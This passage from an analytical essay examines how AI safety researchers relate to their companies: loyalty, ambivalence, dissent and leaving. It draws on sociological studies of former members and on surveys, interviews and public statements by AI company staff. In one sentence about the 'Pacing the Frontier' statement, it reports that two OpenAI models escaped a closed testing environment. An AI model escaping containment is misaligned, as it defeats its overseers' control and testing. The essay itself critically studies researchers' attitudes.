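Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own reflections. These sources let them describe the stance and its difficulties, but could not show whether tempered radicals change their organizations more than people who quit do. Small wins are especially hard to judge. If a safety team persuades its company to delay a model by two weeks for extra tests, the delay may set a precedent, or it may help the company present the same release more favorably.

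### Becoming an ex

Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh was a nun before she became a sociologist. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), she interviewed 185 people who had left a role that was important to them, including former nuns, doctors, convicts and alcoholics, divorced people, and mothers who had given up custody of their children. Despite these differences, she thought most of them had gone through the same four stages:

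1. **First doubts.** People begin to question a role they had taken for granted, often because the organization changes, they burn out, or a relationship goes wrong. They look for evidence that supports the doubt and for friends who take it seriously.
2. **Seeking alternatives.** They compare the role with others they could have, and may start to imitate people who already have them.
3. **The turning point.** Something happens that makes them decide. It can be a serious event or a trivial last straw, and it gives them a reason they can announce to other people.
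4. **Creating the ex-role.** They have to work out how to be someone who used to be a nun or a doctor, while other people still treat them partly as if they were one.

Friends sometimes noticed the doubts before the person admitted them. This fits Ashforth and colleagues' view that people may not be conscious of their ambivalence. After the turning point, many of Ebaugh's interviewees felt for a time that they belonged nowhere.

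According to Ebaugh, former members differ from people who never belonged because the old role remains part of how they see themselves and how others see them. She called this "role residual". Journalists who introduce someone as "a former OpenAI researcher" keep the old role in public view, even if the person has become absorbed in something else.

Ebaugh's turning points also suggest caution about the reasons people give for quitting. If a researcher resigns after a rushed launch, the launch may have changed her mind, or it may have given her a respectable reason for a decision she had nearly made. An ambivalent employee and one who had planned to leave for a year could cite the same event.

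Everyone Ebaugh interviewed had left, so her interviews cannot show how often people have serious doubts and get over them. The interviewees were also looking back, and people tend to remember a confused period as a clear sequence. Researchers would have to interview members before they decided whether to leave, and keep interviewing those who stayed, to find out how well the four stages describe what happens.

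### Penn State alumni after the Sandusky scandal

One study came close to observing former members as they worked out where they stood. In November 2011, prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky, a retired assistant coach of Penn State's football team, with sexually abusing children, and a court later convicted him. Within a week of his arrest, the university's trustees removed its president and its revered head coach, Joe Paterno. Thousands of graduates wrote or called to give their opinions.

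Eury, Kreiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Past Is Not Dead*, obtained 25,335 communications that 14,309 alumni had sent by December 2012. They read the messages in batches of 40 to 60 and revised their categories as they went. After about 1,000 messages, the categories had stopped changing, but they coded roughly 500 more to be thorough. They relied mostly on emails but also used letters to the alumni magazine and several alumni surveys.

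They introduced the term "legacy identification" for the part of people's self-definition that they keep from earlier membership. One alumnus had receipts for $11,620 in gifts to the university and a wardrobe consisting largely of its logo. The scandal set this attachment against shame in the present and uncertainty about the future. Eury and colleagues sorted the responses into five kinds:

- **Unconditional identification.** Some alumni declared their loyalty to Penn State and expressed nothing negative about it.
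- **Disidentification.** Others renounced the university. One had been urging a 14-year-old son to consider Penn State and now ruled it out.
- **Reconciled identification.** Some had struggled with the news and decided to keep supporting the university. One wrote of being less proud than before and of thinking about the good things whenever "that sick feeling" returned.
- **Selective identification.** Some supported one part of the university and rejected another. One couple stopped giving to Penn State but kept giving to its student dance marathon, which raises money for children with cancer.
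- **Conditional identification.** Some suspended their support until the university met their demands, usually that particular leaders go.

Eury and colleagues treat the last three as forms of ambivalent identification, and most of the messages fell into these. This surprised them, because earlier research had led them to expect people to distance themselves from a disgraced organization. Alumni directed most of their anger at particular people, above all the trustees, and at outsiders such as the media. Blaming someone specific let alumni keep their good opinion of the university.

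Selective identification resembles split identification, but Eury and colleagues distinguish the two. Voice of the Faithful's members split their identification together, as a way of coping until the Church changed. Selective identification is something an individual does alone, can involve many targets, and may be permanent. A researcher who tells friends that she loves her team but can't stand the executives is identifying selectively. Researchers who write to the board together, demanding that the company return to its founding principles, are closer to the Catholic reformers.

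The category of disidentification is less convincing. It includes people who said they were embarrassed to admit they had gone to Penn State, which could equally indicate ambivalence. It also includes people who cancelled their donations and asked the university not to contact them, who might have been starting to lose interest. Few of the published examples show people defining themselves as the university's opponents.

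The sample was also limited to the roughly 2 percent of Penn State's 673,000 alumni who wrote. People who had stopped caring about the university had little reason to write, so the study captured almost no de-identification. Most people wrote once, so the study can't show whether someone who was conditional in November had become reconciled by June. Writers also reported what they intended to do about donations, football tickets and the like, but Eury and colleagues did not check whether they did it.

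The university met some of the demands by replacing its president and many of its trustees. Yet Athletic Business' *Penn State Still Grappling with Sandusky Fallout* describes a board meeting six years after the scandal at which Anthony Lubrano, one of nine trustees elected by alumni, accused the university of deceiving its graduates. Some of the other 29 trustees walked out. Meeting people's conditions may not win them back if they add new ones, or if they and the leaders disagree about what happened. Lubrano was still serving on the board, so years of public criticism need not mean that someone has rejected the institution.

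Some employees are also sentimental about their organizations, though university graduates may be unusually so. Eury and colleagues describe how current and former staff of the supermarket chain Market Basket joined forces in 2014 to bring back a chief executive who had been forced out. One had left 15 years earlier and still felt part of the family. They also cite research by Petriglieri on executives at the oil company BP after the Gulf of Mexico spill, some of whom came to identify with BP again by working on the clean-up. If safety researchers react similarly, asking them to help fix a company's failure could restore their attachment to it better than reassuring them about the failure.

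Legacy identification can also affect people who never leave. Employees may compare a company with what it was under earlier leaders and identify more with the old version. A researcher who joined an AI company when it had 100 employees could be loyal to the company as it was then and feel like a former member while still working there.

### Defectors, whistleblowers and apostates

Ebaugh and Eury's team studied mainly how leaving affects a person's sense of self. The sociologist David Bromley, in *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), argued that a leaver's eventual role depends heavily on the organization's standing in the society around it. He distinguished three situations.

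Some organizations, such as established churches, have so much public trust that they can settle disputes with members privately. People who leave such an organization are usually **defectors**. They negotiate their exit with its leaders, who control the process, and there is little public argument. A priest who asks his bishop to release him from his vows is a defector in this sense.

Other organizations, including most businesses, are legitimate but have rivals and regulators. Their dissidents may become **whistleblowers**, who take evidence of wrongdoing to an outside authority such as a court or agency. The organization can attack the whistleblower's motives, and there are accepted procedures for deciding who is right.

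A third kind of group has few allies and many enemies, who regard it as dangerous. Bromley's main example is new religious movements that opponents call cults. An **apostate** is someone who leaves such a group and joins the campaign against it, which most people who leave do not do.

According to Bromley, a group's opponents help shape the apostate's story. The opponents need witnesses, and the leaver needs friends and an explanation of why she joined something that everyone around her now considers sinister. The result is usually what Bromley calls a captivity narrative, in which an innocent person falls under the group's control, suffers, and then escapes or is rescued to warn others. This story excuses the leaver and condemns the group. The opponents also decide whom to invite to speak, so an account that doesn't fit may never reach an audience.

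There is some evidence that contact with a group's opponents influences how former members describe their membership. Trudy Solomon surveyed about 100 former members of the Unification Church, a religious movement from South Korea, in the early 1980s. Those who had contact with the movement's organized opponents were more likely to explain their membership as brainwashing. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial religious groups of their own accord. About two-thirds considered themselves wiser for the experience, and about one in ten felt duped or brainwashed. But people who already felt wronged may also have sought out opponents.

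AI companies fit Bromley's second situation best, but people disagree about how legitimate they are. Investors and governments treat them as respectable businesses, while some campaigners consider them a threat to everyone. A former researcher who gives the same evidence to a regulator and to a protest group could count as a whistleblower with the regulator and an apostate with the protest group.

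We can't infer how someone feels about the organization from any of these roles. A whistleblower may report her company because she still identifies with it and wants it to behave better, and a defector who hates the company may keep quiet to protect a job reference.

### Can former members be believed?

The sociologist Bryan Wilson thought scholars and courts should be very wary of apostates' testimony. He argued that apostates have to justify both having joined and having left, and that the easiest way is to blame their former associates. They may also learn to rehearse an atrocity story, especially when journalists or campaigners reward them for it. Over time, they may remember the rehearsed story better than the events.

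Wilson was right that apostates have motives to distort the past, but so do current members, who have friends, positions and sometimes incomes to protect, and leaders, who have the most to lose. A researcher who excludes everyone with a motive will have nobody left to interview. Former members may also be the only people who know what happened inside and are free to describe it.

Deborah Layton escaped in May 1978 from Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana run by Jim Jones's religious group, the Peoples Temple. The next month she swore in an affidavit that its members were rehearsing mass suicide, and more than 900 people died there that November. Wilson's argument would discount her testimony, because she had only recently left and had every reason to think badly of the group.

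One case can't establish how often former members are right. Benjamin Zablocki studied members of religious communities more systematically and found that accounts from those who had left were about as reliable as accounts from those who had stayed. Reliable here means consistent, though, and someone can repeatedly give the same wrong account.

Judging individual claims makes more sense than judging whole classes of witness. Layton described rehearsals that had taken place where she lived. A former member's account of what the leaders secretly wanted is much weaker evidence. Dates, documents and agreement among people who left separately make an account more credible, while stories that share the same striking phrases may have a common source. A former AI researcher's description of a meeting she attended should therefore count for more than her theory of the chief executive's character.

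Former members are not always entirely free to speak. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, own shares in the company or hope to work with old colleagues again. Those who speak publicly are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of those who know something.

### How AI companies differ from these settings

The organizations in these studies are unlike AI companies in ways that affect both who stays and what staying means.

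| | Money | Length of membership | Cost of leaving | Support outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholic reformers** | Members donate | Usually since childhood | Often family ties and religious practice | Other dissatisfied Catholics |
| **Amway distributors** | Uncertain earnings from sales | No fixed term | Mostly ties to other distributors | Friends and family who never joined |
| **Penn State alumni** | Graduates may donate | A few years of study, then life as alumni | Few practical costs, but the degree remains | Other alumni |
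| **Safety researchers** | Salary and often shares | Usually a few years | Pay, colleagues and access to the best models | The safety community |

Pay makes it harder to interpret why researchers stay. A researcher who objects to her executives but keeps working may stay because she cares about the company or because she wants her shares. Catholics are not paid to attend Mass, so one who objects to the bishops but still goes every Sunday probably cares about the Church. High pay makes departures easier to interpret, because someone who gives up a large sum to leave has shown more conviction than an alumnus who threatens by email to withhold a donation.

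AI companies have also had less time to become part of their employees' identities. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody has worked there for more than about five years. But Eury and colleagues suspect that membership leaves a stronger legacy when it coincides with a formative period, such as a first job in a chosen career or work under an important mentor. Five years that include both might leave a stronger legacy than 20 years that include neither.

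Most safety researchers can find other work fairly easily because their skills are in demand. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave an organization have less reason to try to change it, unless loyalty keeps them from leaving. Catholics who regard theirs as the one true Church have no equivalent church to join, which may be why Voice of the Faithful's members put so much effort into reform. At AI companies, the most dissatisfied researchers may leave before they organize anything. A study of only those who remain would then underestimate how much dissatisfaction there has been.

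The safety community differs from the outside groups in the other studies because many researchers belonged to it before they joined a company. Bromley's apostates found new allies among the enemies of their old group, whereas a safety researcher who quits may be going back to people she has known since university. They could influence how she tells her story, but they may also have influenced how she saw the company while she worked there, and even why she joined.

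Quitting also does less for a worried safety researcher than for most people who leave an organization. A former Amway distributor no longer has to care whether Amway's promises are true. Hirschman pointed out that some organizations go on affecting people who have left them, as a failing state school affects parents who have moved their children elsewhere but still live among its graduates. Similarly, a researcher who believes that her company's models could be catastrophic would be no safer after resigning. She therefore has a reason unrelated to her identity to keep talking about the company, so her continued criticism is weaker evidence of disidentification than a former Amway distributor's would be.

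## Interviews and surveys of researchers at AI companies

Psychologists have measured identification and ambivalence among engineers, hospital staff and call-centre workers. Several groups have interviewed or surveyed people at AI companies about the risks of AI, the ways to report a concern and the reasons people keep quiet, but none used scales for identification or ambivalence.

Knowing whether researchers trust a company's chief executive leaves much unknown about how they feel about the company. If 60 of a company's 100 safety researchers told a pollster that they distrusted the chief executive, some of them might love the company, and others might feel torn about it, oppose it, or see it as a place to do interesting work until something better came along.

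To tell these people apart, someone would have to ask them about the company and about its leaders in separate questions, do so more than once, and ask product staff the same questions, since they may be just as ambivalent. Until someone does this, any figure for how many safety researchers are ambivalent is a guess, and so is any claim that a particular launch made more of them ambivalent.

### Interviews about automating AI research

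Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers whether AI will take over the work of building better AI (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). If each system could design a more capable successor, progress might accelerate until people could no longer follow or control it.

The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14 percent) agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven of the 25 (28 percent) worked at what the team called frontier companies, meaning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Another four had previously worked at one, so current and former staff made up 44 percent of the sample. Most of the others were academics.

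The team found seven participants by searching published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and the recommendations of earlier participants. Some of those contacts came through MATS, the safety training programme, so the sample may lean towards the safety community, but the team also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. The paper describes all 11 current and former company staff as research scientists, so they may have worked on safety, on making models more capable, or on both.

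Of the 25 participants, 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the current company staff said they and their colleagues discussed it regularly, and that the company encouraged these discussions. Participant 6 was impressed that leaders knew about the worries and that they "talk openly about them, and bring them up on their own". Participant 7 said even colleagues who doubted that AI would become so capable had these conversations, and that leaders encouraged them to. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) later added that the discussions regularly reach chief executives.

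These answers count against the idea that researchers at AI companies generally distrust their leaders. Participant 6's praise is more convincing because the interviewers had no planned question about leaders. They asked whether colleagues talked about the subject and whether they were worried or excited.

Still, this is one person's opinion of the leaders of one company, which Field and colleagues did not name. Participant 6 also expected AI to improve gradually and observably, so may have had less to disagree with executives about than a colleague who expected a sudden loss of control. The interviewers did not ask whether staff trusted their leaders to act on the worries, so the lack of complaints about this is weak evidence that they did.

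Two participants' remarks about academics also hint at identification. Participant 7 thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and Participant 6 found it "ironic" that academics seemed less informed than many members of the public. Tajfel and Turner would expect such favourable comparisons to strengthen people's attachment to their group. The group here seems to be AI companies in general, though, so a researcher could make the same comparison after moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Company staff may also be right that they see progress sooner than academics do.

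Company staff seem to care about safety measures at least as much as outsiders do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed experts and found that those from AI companies agreed more on average with proposed safety practices than those from universities or civil society did, though no single practice showed a significant difference. But a researcher might support outside audits because her company already commissions them or because it refuses to, and these reasons would suggest very different feelings about the company.

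### What insiders know about reporting channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. It interviewed current and former employees and contractors for *AI Companies*, its campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system, but gives no percentage or number of interviews.

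AIWI also quotes from an anonymous survey of insiders. One respondent was not well informed about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, taking the training could suggest to managers that an employee had a concern to report.

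Employees may distrust a reporting channel without being ambivalent about the company. Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, could be devoted to her company and still doubt that its lawyers would protect her. She could also dislike the company but trust the channel, perhaps because an outside firm runs it.

AIWI, a whistleblower group, draws its evidence from people willing to talk to it, and its findings support a change it is campaigning for. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the campaigners say that every insider they had spoken to wanted companies to publish their policies. This unanimity suggests that they had mostly spoken to people who already shared their concerns. They also concede that some reporting systems may work fairly well, and that insiders had given them an "okay" impression of one company's system. But they argue that neither they nor the insiders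 can know how well these systems work unless companies publish their policies and results.

A larger survey could replace "a large share" with a number. AIWI designed one with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, xAI and Meta. The survey has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. It covers whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not intend to compare companies, so the results are unlikely to show whether staff at one company trust their channels more than staff at another.

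An anonymous survey also needs a way to keep out people who don't work at these companies. AIWI plans to control how people reach the questionnaire, include trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and remove contradictory responses. It also says it will monitor data on how people complete the survey, though it promises on the same page to collect no metadata. Nervous employees who notice this might decide not to take part.

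### The claim that 82 percent have stayed silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In the survey, 82 percent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing shares in the company.

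The 82 percent figure covers more than safety, because the agency asked about safety, capability or accuracy concerns. It could include people who said nothing after noticing that a sales pitch exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy. The share who had stayed silent about a danger could be much smaller.

"AI workers" is also a broad term that could include both a researcher testing models for deception at Anthropic and a programmer adding a chatbot to a shop's website. The result would apply to safety researchers only if the agency had sampled enough of them, and nothing in the term suggests that it did. Marketing agencies also have a reason to publish striking numbers, since these attract press coverage. The number could still be right, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often safety researchers stay silent.

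Even an accurate figure would need to be compared with figures from other professions. Most people who have worked for several years have probably kept quiet in a meeting at least once to protect their careers. If 80 percent of accountants said the same, the result would be weak evidence of anything specific to AI companies.

The reasons people gave are more interesting than the 82 percent, because they suggest that silence isn't necessarily a sign of ambivalence. Mignonac and colleagues found that ambivalent employees were more likely to withhold their ideas and opinions, but someone who fears an industry blacklist has a reason to keep quiet at any AI company, however she feels about her own. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* similarly concludes that engineers know about ethical risks but that workplace culture prevents them from acting.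 The researchers plan to test this in a larger survey.

### Axios on staff who distrust executives

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, gave a much bleaker account of company leaders than Participant 6 had. It reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and multiple employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

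Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Journalism has some advantages over a survey, since a reporter can ask follow-up questions, compare accounts and ask the companies to respond. Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious argument is going on, but not what share of employees distrust their executives. Reporters look for people who have information and are willing to share it, and contented employees have less reason to reply.

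The companies disputed that they would put profits first. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and noted that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. A delay is better evidence than a promise because the company has to give something up, but it doesn't show what executives would do if they had to give up much more.

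Participant 6 and Mills's sources could both be right. Leaders can talk openly about a danger while their staff doubt that they would give up revenue to avoid it. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while their companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. More than a year also passed between the interviews and the article, and models became far more capable in that time.

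The complaints Mills reported are about executives, so "distrust of leaders" describes them best. People who fear that executives will choose profits may still believe in the company's mission, which would fit split identification, or may have come to see themselves as the company's opponents, which would fit disidentification.

The article also cannot show that distrust has grown. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. One of the report's co-authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". Different people collected the two accounts from different employees, so a change in tone could come from the choice of sources.

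### Who answers, and who is afraid to

Recruitment alone could make the same safety team look mostly trusting or mostly distrustful, even if everyone answers honestly. In a hypothetical team of 100, 20 people distrust the executives. If 10 percent of the distrustful members and 40 percent of the others answer a company survey, 2 of the 34 respondents, or 6 percent, are distrustful. If a reporter then contacts everyone, and 30 percent of the distrustful members and 5 percent of the others reply, 6 of the 10 sources, or 60 percent, are distrustful. With these invented response rates, neither result is close to the true figure of 20 percent.

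Nonresponse also limits what can be concluded from the interviews about automated AI research. Twenty participants agreed that it was among the most severe and urgent risks, but another 157 people were invited and did not take part. The share of all invitees who agreed could be anywhere from 11 percent, if all 157 disagreed, to 97 percent, if all 157 agreed. The real share is presumably well inside that range, but the interviews don't provide enough information to estimate it more precisely.

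Fear of exposure affects who takes part as well as what they say. AIWI concluded that over 12 months, far more insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists than did so publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list of signatories copied from a staff statement in July 2026. On that list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, even though, according to Field, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity rather than hide from their managers. Still, a study that required names would lose many of these people.

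To protect identities, Field and colleagues replaced employers' names with general descriptions and let participants review their quotations before publication. AIWI makes every question optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. These precautions are sensible when teams are small, but they make it hard to compare companies or separate safety researchers from other staff. Following the same people over time is harder still, because researchers must link each person's answers, and worried employees may not trust them to keep the link secure.

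*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests surveying company employees on whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge to stop work. The answers would show what employees might do together, but might not distinguish loyal reformers from outright opponents, since both could sign. Field suggests that the American government run a permanent programme of anonymized interviews with researchers at the top companies to learn what they expect AI to do. Interviewers could also ask about the company and its leaders, and repeat those questions after each major release. Researchers might be less candid with a government that can restrict their employer's products, especially if they still identify with the company.

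## What safety researchers who stay say and sign

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just publicly resigned. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote the rest of the post, in which Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

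Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread the same night. He began by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

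Journalists have reported similar worries from anonymous employees. Hubinger and Marks signed their posts, so readers know how close they are to the work, but their managers can read them too.

### Distrust, worry or mixed feelings?

Neither Hubinger nor Marks accused Anthropic's leaders of anything, and Hubinger credited the company with good faith. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests that executives are frightened rather than complacent, although a reader might think worse of executives who are frightened and carry on.

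Their statements fit a worry about the whole industry much better. Marks wrote about "AI developers", not Anthropic, and blamed competition. Other current employees in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) also spoke for a wider group than their company. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry common among peers. Drake Thomas of Anthropic offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and expected many "colleagues across the industry" to do the same. People who call a competitor's staff their colleagues may identify with a profession or the safety community at least as much as with their employer.

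Hubinger's estimate isn't a sign of estrangement either, since plenty of people who have never worked at Anthropic evidently have similar fears. Nolan compares the estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey questions covered a different period from Hubinger's estimate.

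The case for mixed feelings about membership rests on Hubinger's combination of praise and doubt, which doesn't necessarily imply such feelings. A surgeon can say her team is doing its best for a patient it may well lose without being torn about the hospital. Hubinger judged how likely the work was to succeed, and did not say he was embarrassed to belong to the company or wanted to distance himself from it. He also wrote "we", which fits identification, though people say "we" about their employer out of habit. His first "we" seems to mean everyone who builds AI, and his second seems to mean Anthropic.

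The lack of complaints about leaders is only weak evidence that he and Marks trust them. Some employees who spoke anonymously to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Someone with that fear has good reasons to leave it out of a signed post.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying much the same as his staff. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argues that slowing down for even a year or two, and using the time to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). VandeHei and Allen add that OpenAI's leaders had given similar warnings only days earlier.

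Agreement about the danger can hide disagreement about what to do. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) points out that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, yet Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Asking whether the chief executive could have made a public statement therefore helps show whether it expresses distrust. Amodei could have posted most of what Hubinger and Marks wrote.

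### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The same test applies to the largest collective statement by AI company staff, published on 28 July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment.

*Pacing the Frontier* begins by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but that this is not guaranteed. It says that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need a way to gain time. It adds that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier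 of automated AI development".

Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement's signatories are asking for the option to slow down later, not for anyone to pause now. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and 1,171 by 29 July. Nolan put the number at more than 1,300 in September.

Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Google's head of AI safety also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Employees who signed were therefore taking the same public position as their bosses.

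A signature is therefore very weak evidence of whether someone trusts those bosses. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its bosses, and that 60 percent of them sign, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. Then 120 of the 520 signatories, or 23 percent, would be distrustful, compared with 20 percent of the whole company. The most distrustful employees might even be less likely than others to sign, if they thought the request was too weak.

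Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. In The Code's copy of his thread, Marks says that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter, which goes further than its text. An executive could sign because the statement puts off any slowdown until governments can also impose one on competitors, while a researcher could sign because she wants her own company to slow down this year.

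The 76 personal comments published with the statement are more informative than the signatures. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. In Gao's view, no participant will stop alone, so survival depends on coordination. Gao's description includes OpenAI among those who will not stop, but as caught in the race along with everyone else.

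Google staff made similar comments. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, was shocked by the recent pace and wanted much better coordination. Laura Weidinger warned against "a mindless race" without assurances about governance and safety. Stephanie Chan supported the ability to slow down and cited Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, among the leaders who agreed, so her comment is hard to read as distrust of leaders.

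A few commenters asked more of the companies. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Both still described a problem that the companies share, and neither named any executive as making it worse.

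### Carlsmith on joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, after almost seven years to take a job at Anthropic helping to decide what character and values its model Claude should have. Carlsmith (2025) explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* just before he started, so the essay describes his expectations of the company rather than experience of working there. He showed it to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing, but wrote that he spoke only for himself.

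Carlsmith is at least as pessimistic as Hubinger. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan, that none should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build superintelligence yet.

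He gives two main arguments for joining anyway. The first is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company with the most capable models is well placed to do alignment research on them, set an example for the industry, support regulation and tell the public about dangers, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. But it also adds to the race and speeds up progress. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits the comparison should account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

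Carlsmith's second argument, which doesn't depend on the first, is that a particular job can do good even at a harmful organization. He accepts that, as a first approximation, people who join an organization should expect to strengthen whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful. But he knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers more harmful than Anthropic, and he still thinks they are right to be there. Hubinger's work at Anthropic strikes him the same way. He concludes that whether Anthropic does more good than harm isn't decisive for whether he should work there.

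Unlike Hubinger and Marks, he expresses some doubt about what the company's leaders would do. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In a footnote he says he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. He also mentions other people's complaints that Anthropic's leaders encourage groupthink and overconfidence about how far the company will put safety first, and says he will judge once he has seen the culture up close. It would be too strong to say he distrusts the leaders, since his doubts are mostly about commercial pressure and he refers to the good intentions of the leadership and staff.

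The essay says little about belonging to Anthropic. Carlsmith does not intend to see himself as obliged either to defend the company's conduct or to object whenever he disagrees with it. This fits neutral identification, the stance of someone who is neither a supporter nor an opponent.

He writes very differently about Open Philanthropy. He says it has many flaws, but he is proud to have been part of it and will carry it with him. That resembles the legacy identification that Eury and colleagues found among Penn State's alumni. Some of the contrast comes from the occasion, since people usually thank an employer they are leaving and are careful about one they have not yet joined. Still, the essay shows that new employees may arrive attached to another organization in the safety community.

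Carlsmith does describe mixed feelings near the end. Part of him is excited, and another part "feels heavier" at the thought that humanity is not ready for this kind of work. He could have felt this heaviness about the same job at a university or a government institute, so his words fit ambivalence about the work better than ambivalent identification.

### Achiam and the subpoenas

Joshua Achiam's criticism of OpenAI in October 2025 would have been much harder for a chief executive to make. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to small nonprofits that had taken positions it disliked. They included Encode, which has three staff and had worked on California's AI transparency law, and the Midas Project, which had raised concerns about OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode's Nathan Calvin alleged that OpenAI was using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics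 (Fortune, 2025).

Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

He also defended the company in the same thread. The Decoder reports that he thought OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in debates about regulation, and that he wrote, "Elon is certainly out to get us". He called OpenAI "us" while criticizing what it had done, which fits dissent by someone who identifies with the company and resembles the dissent of the loyal rebels that Dahling and Gutworth studied. The thread shows no sign that he saw OpenAI as an enemy or regretted being part of it.

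Achiam's thread is also better evidence than a signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, because he was criticizing a decision by his own employer, under his own name, and thought it might hurt his career. The July signatories supported a request that their companies had endorsed. However, a head of mission alignment could reasonably consider it his job to notice when the company strays from its mission.

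### Ways of managing the split

Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues describe four responses to ambivalence: avoidance, domination, compromise and holism. Current safety researchers do at least five things in public that resemble these responses.

| What they do | Example | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Say they are writing in a personal capacity | Marks and Wang on extinction | Compromise, by alternating between roles |
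| Attach themselves to a team, a task or the mission | Carlsmith judging his own job separately from Anthropic | Avoidance, by splitting good from bad |
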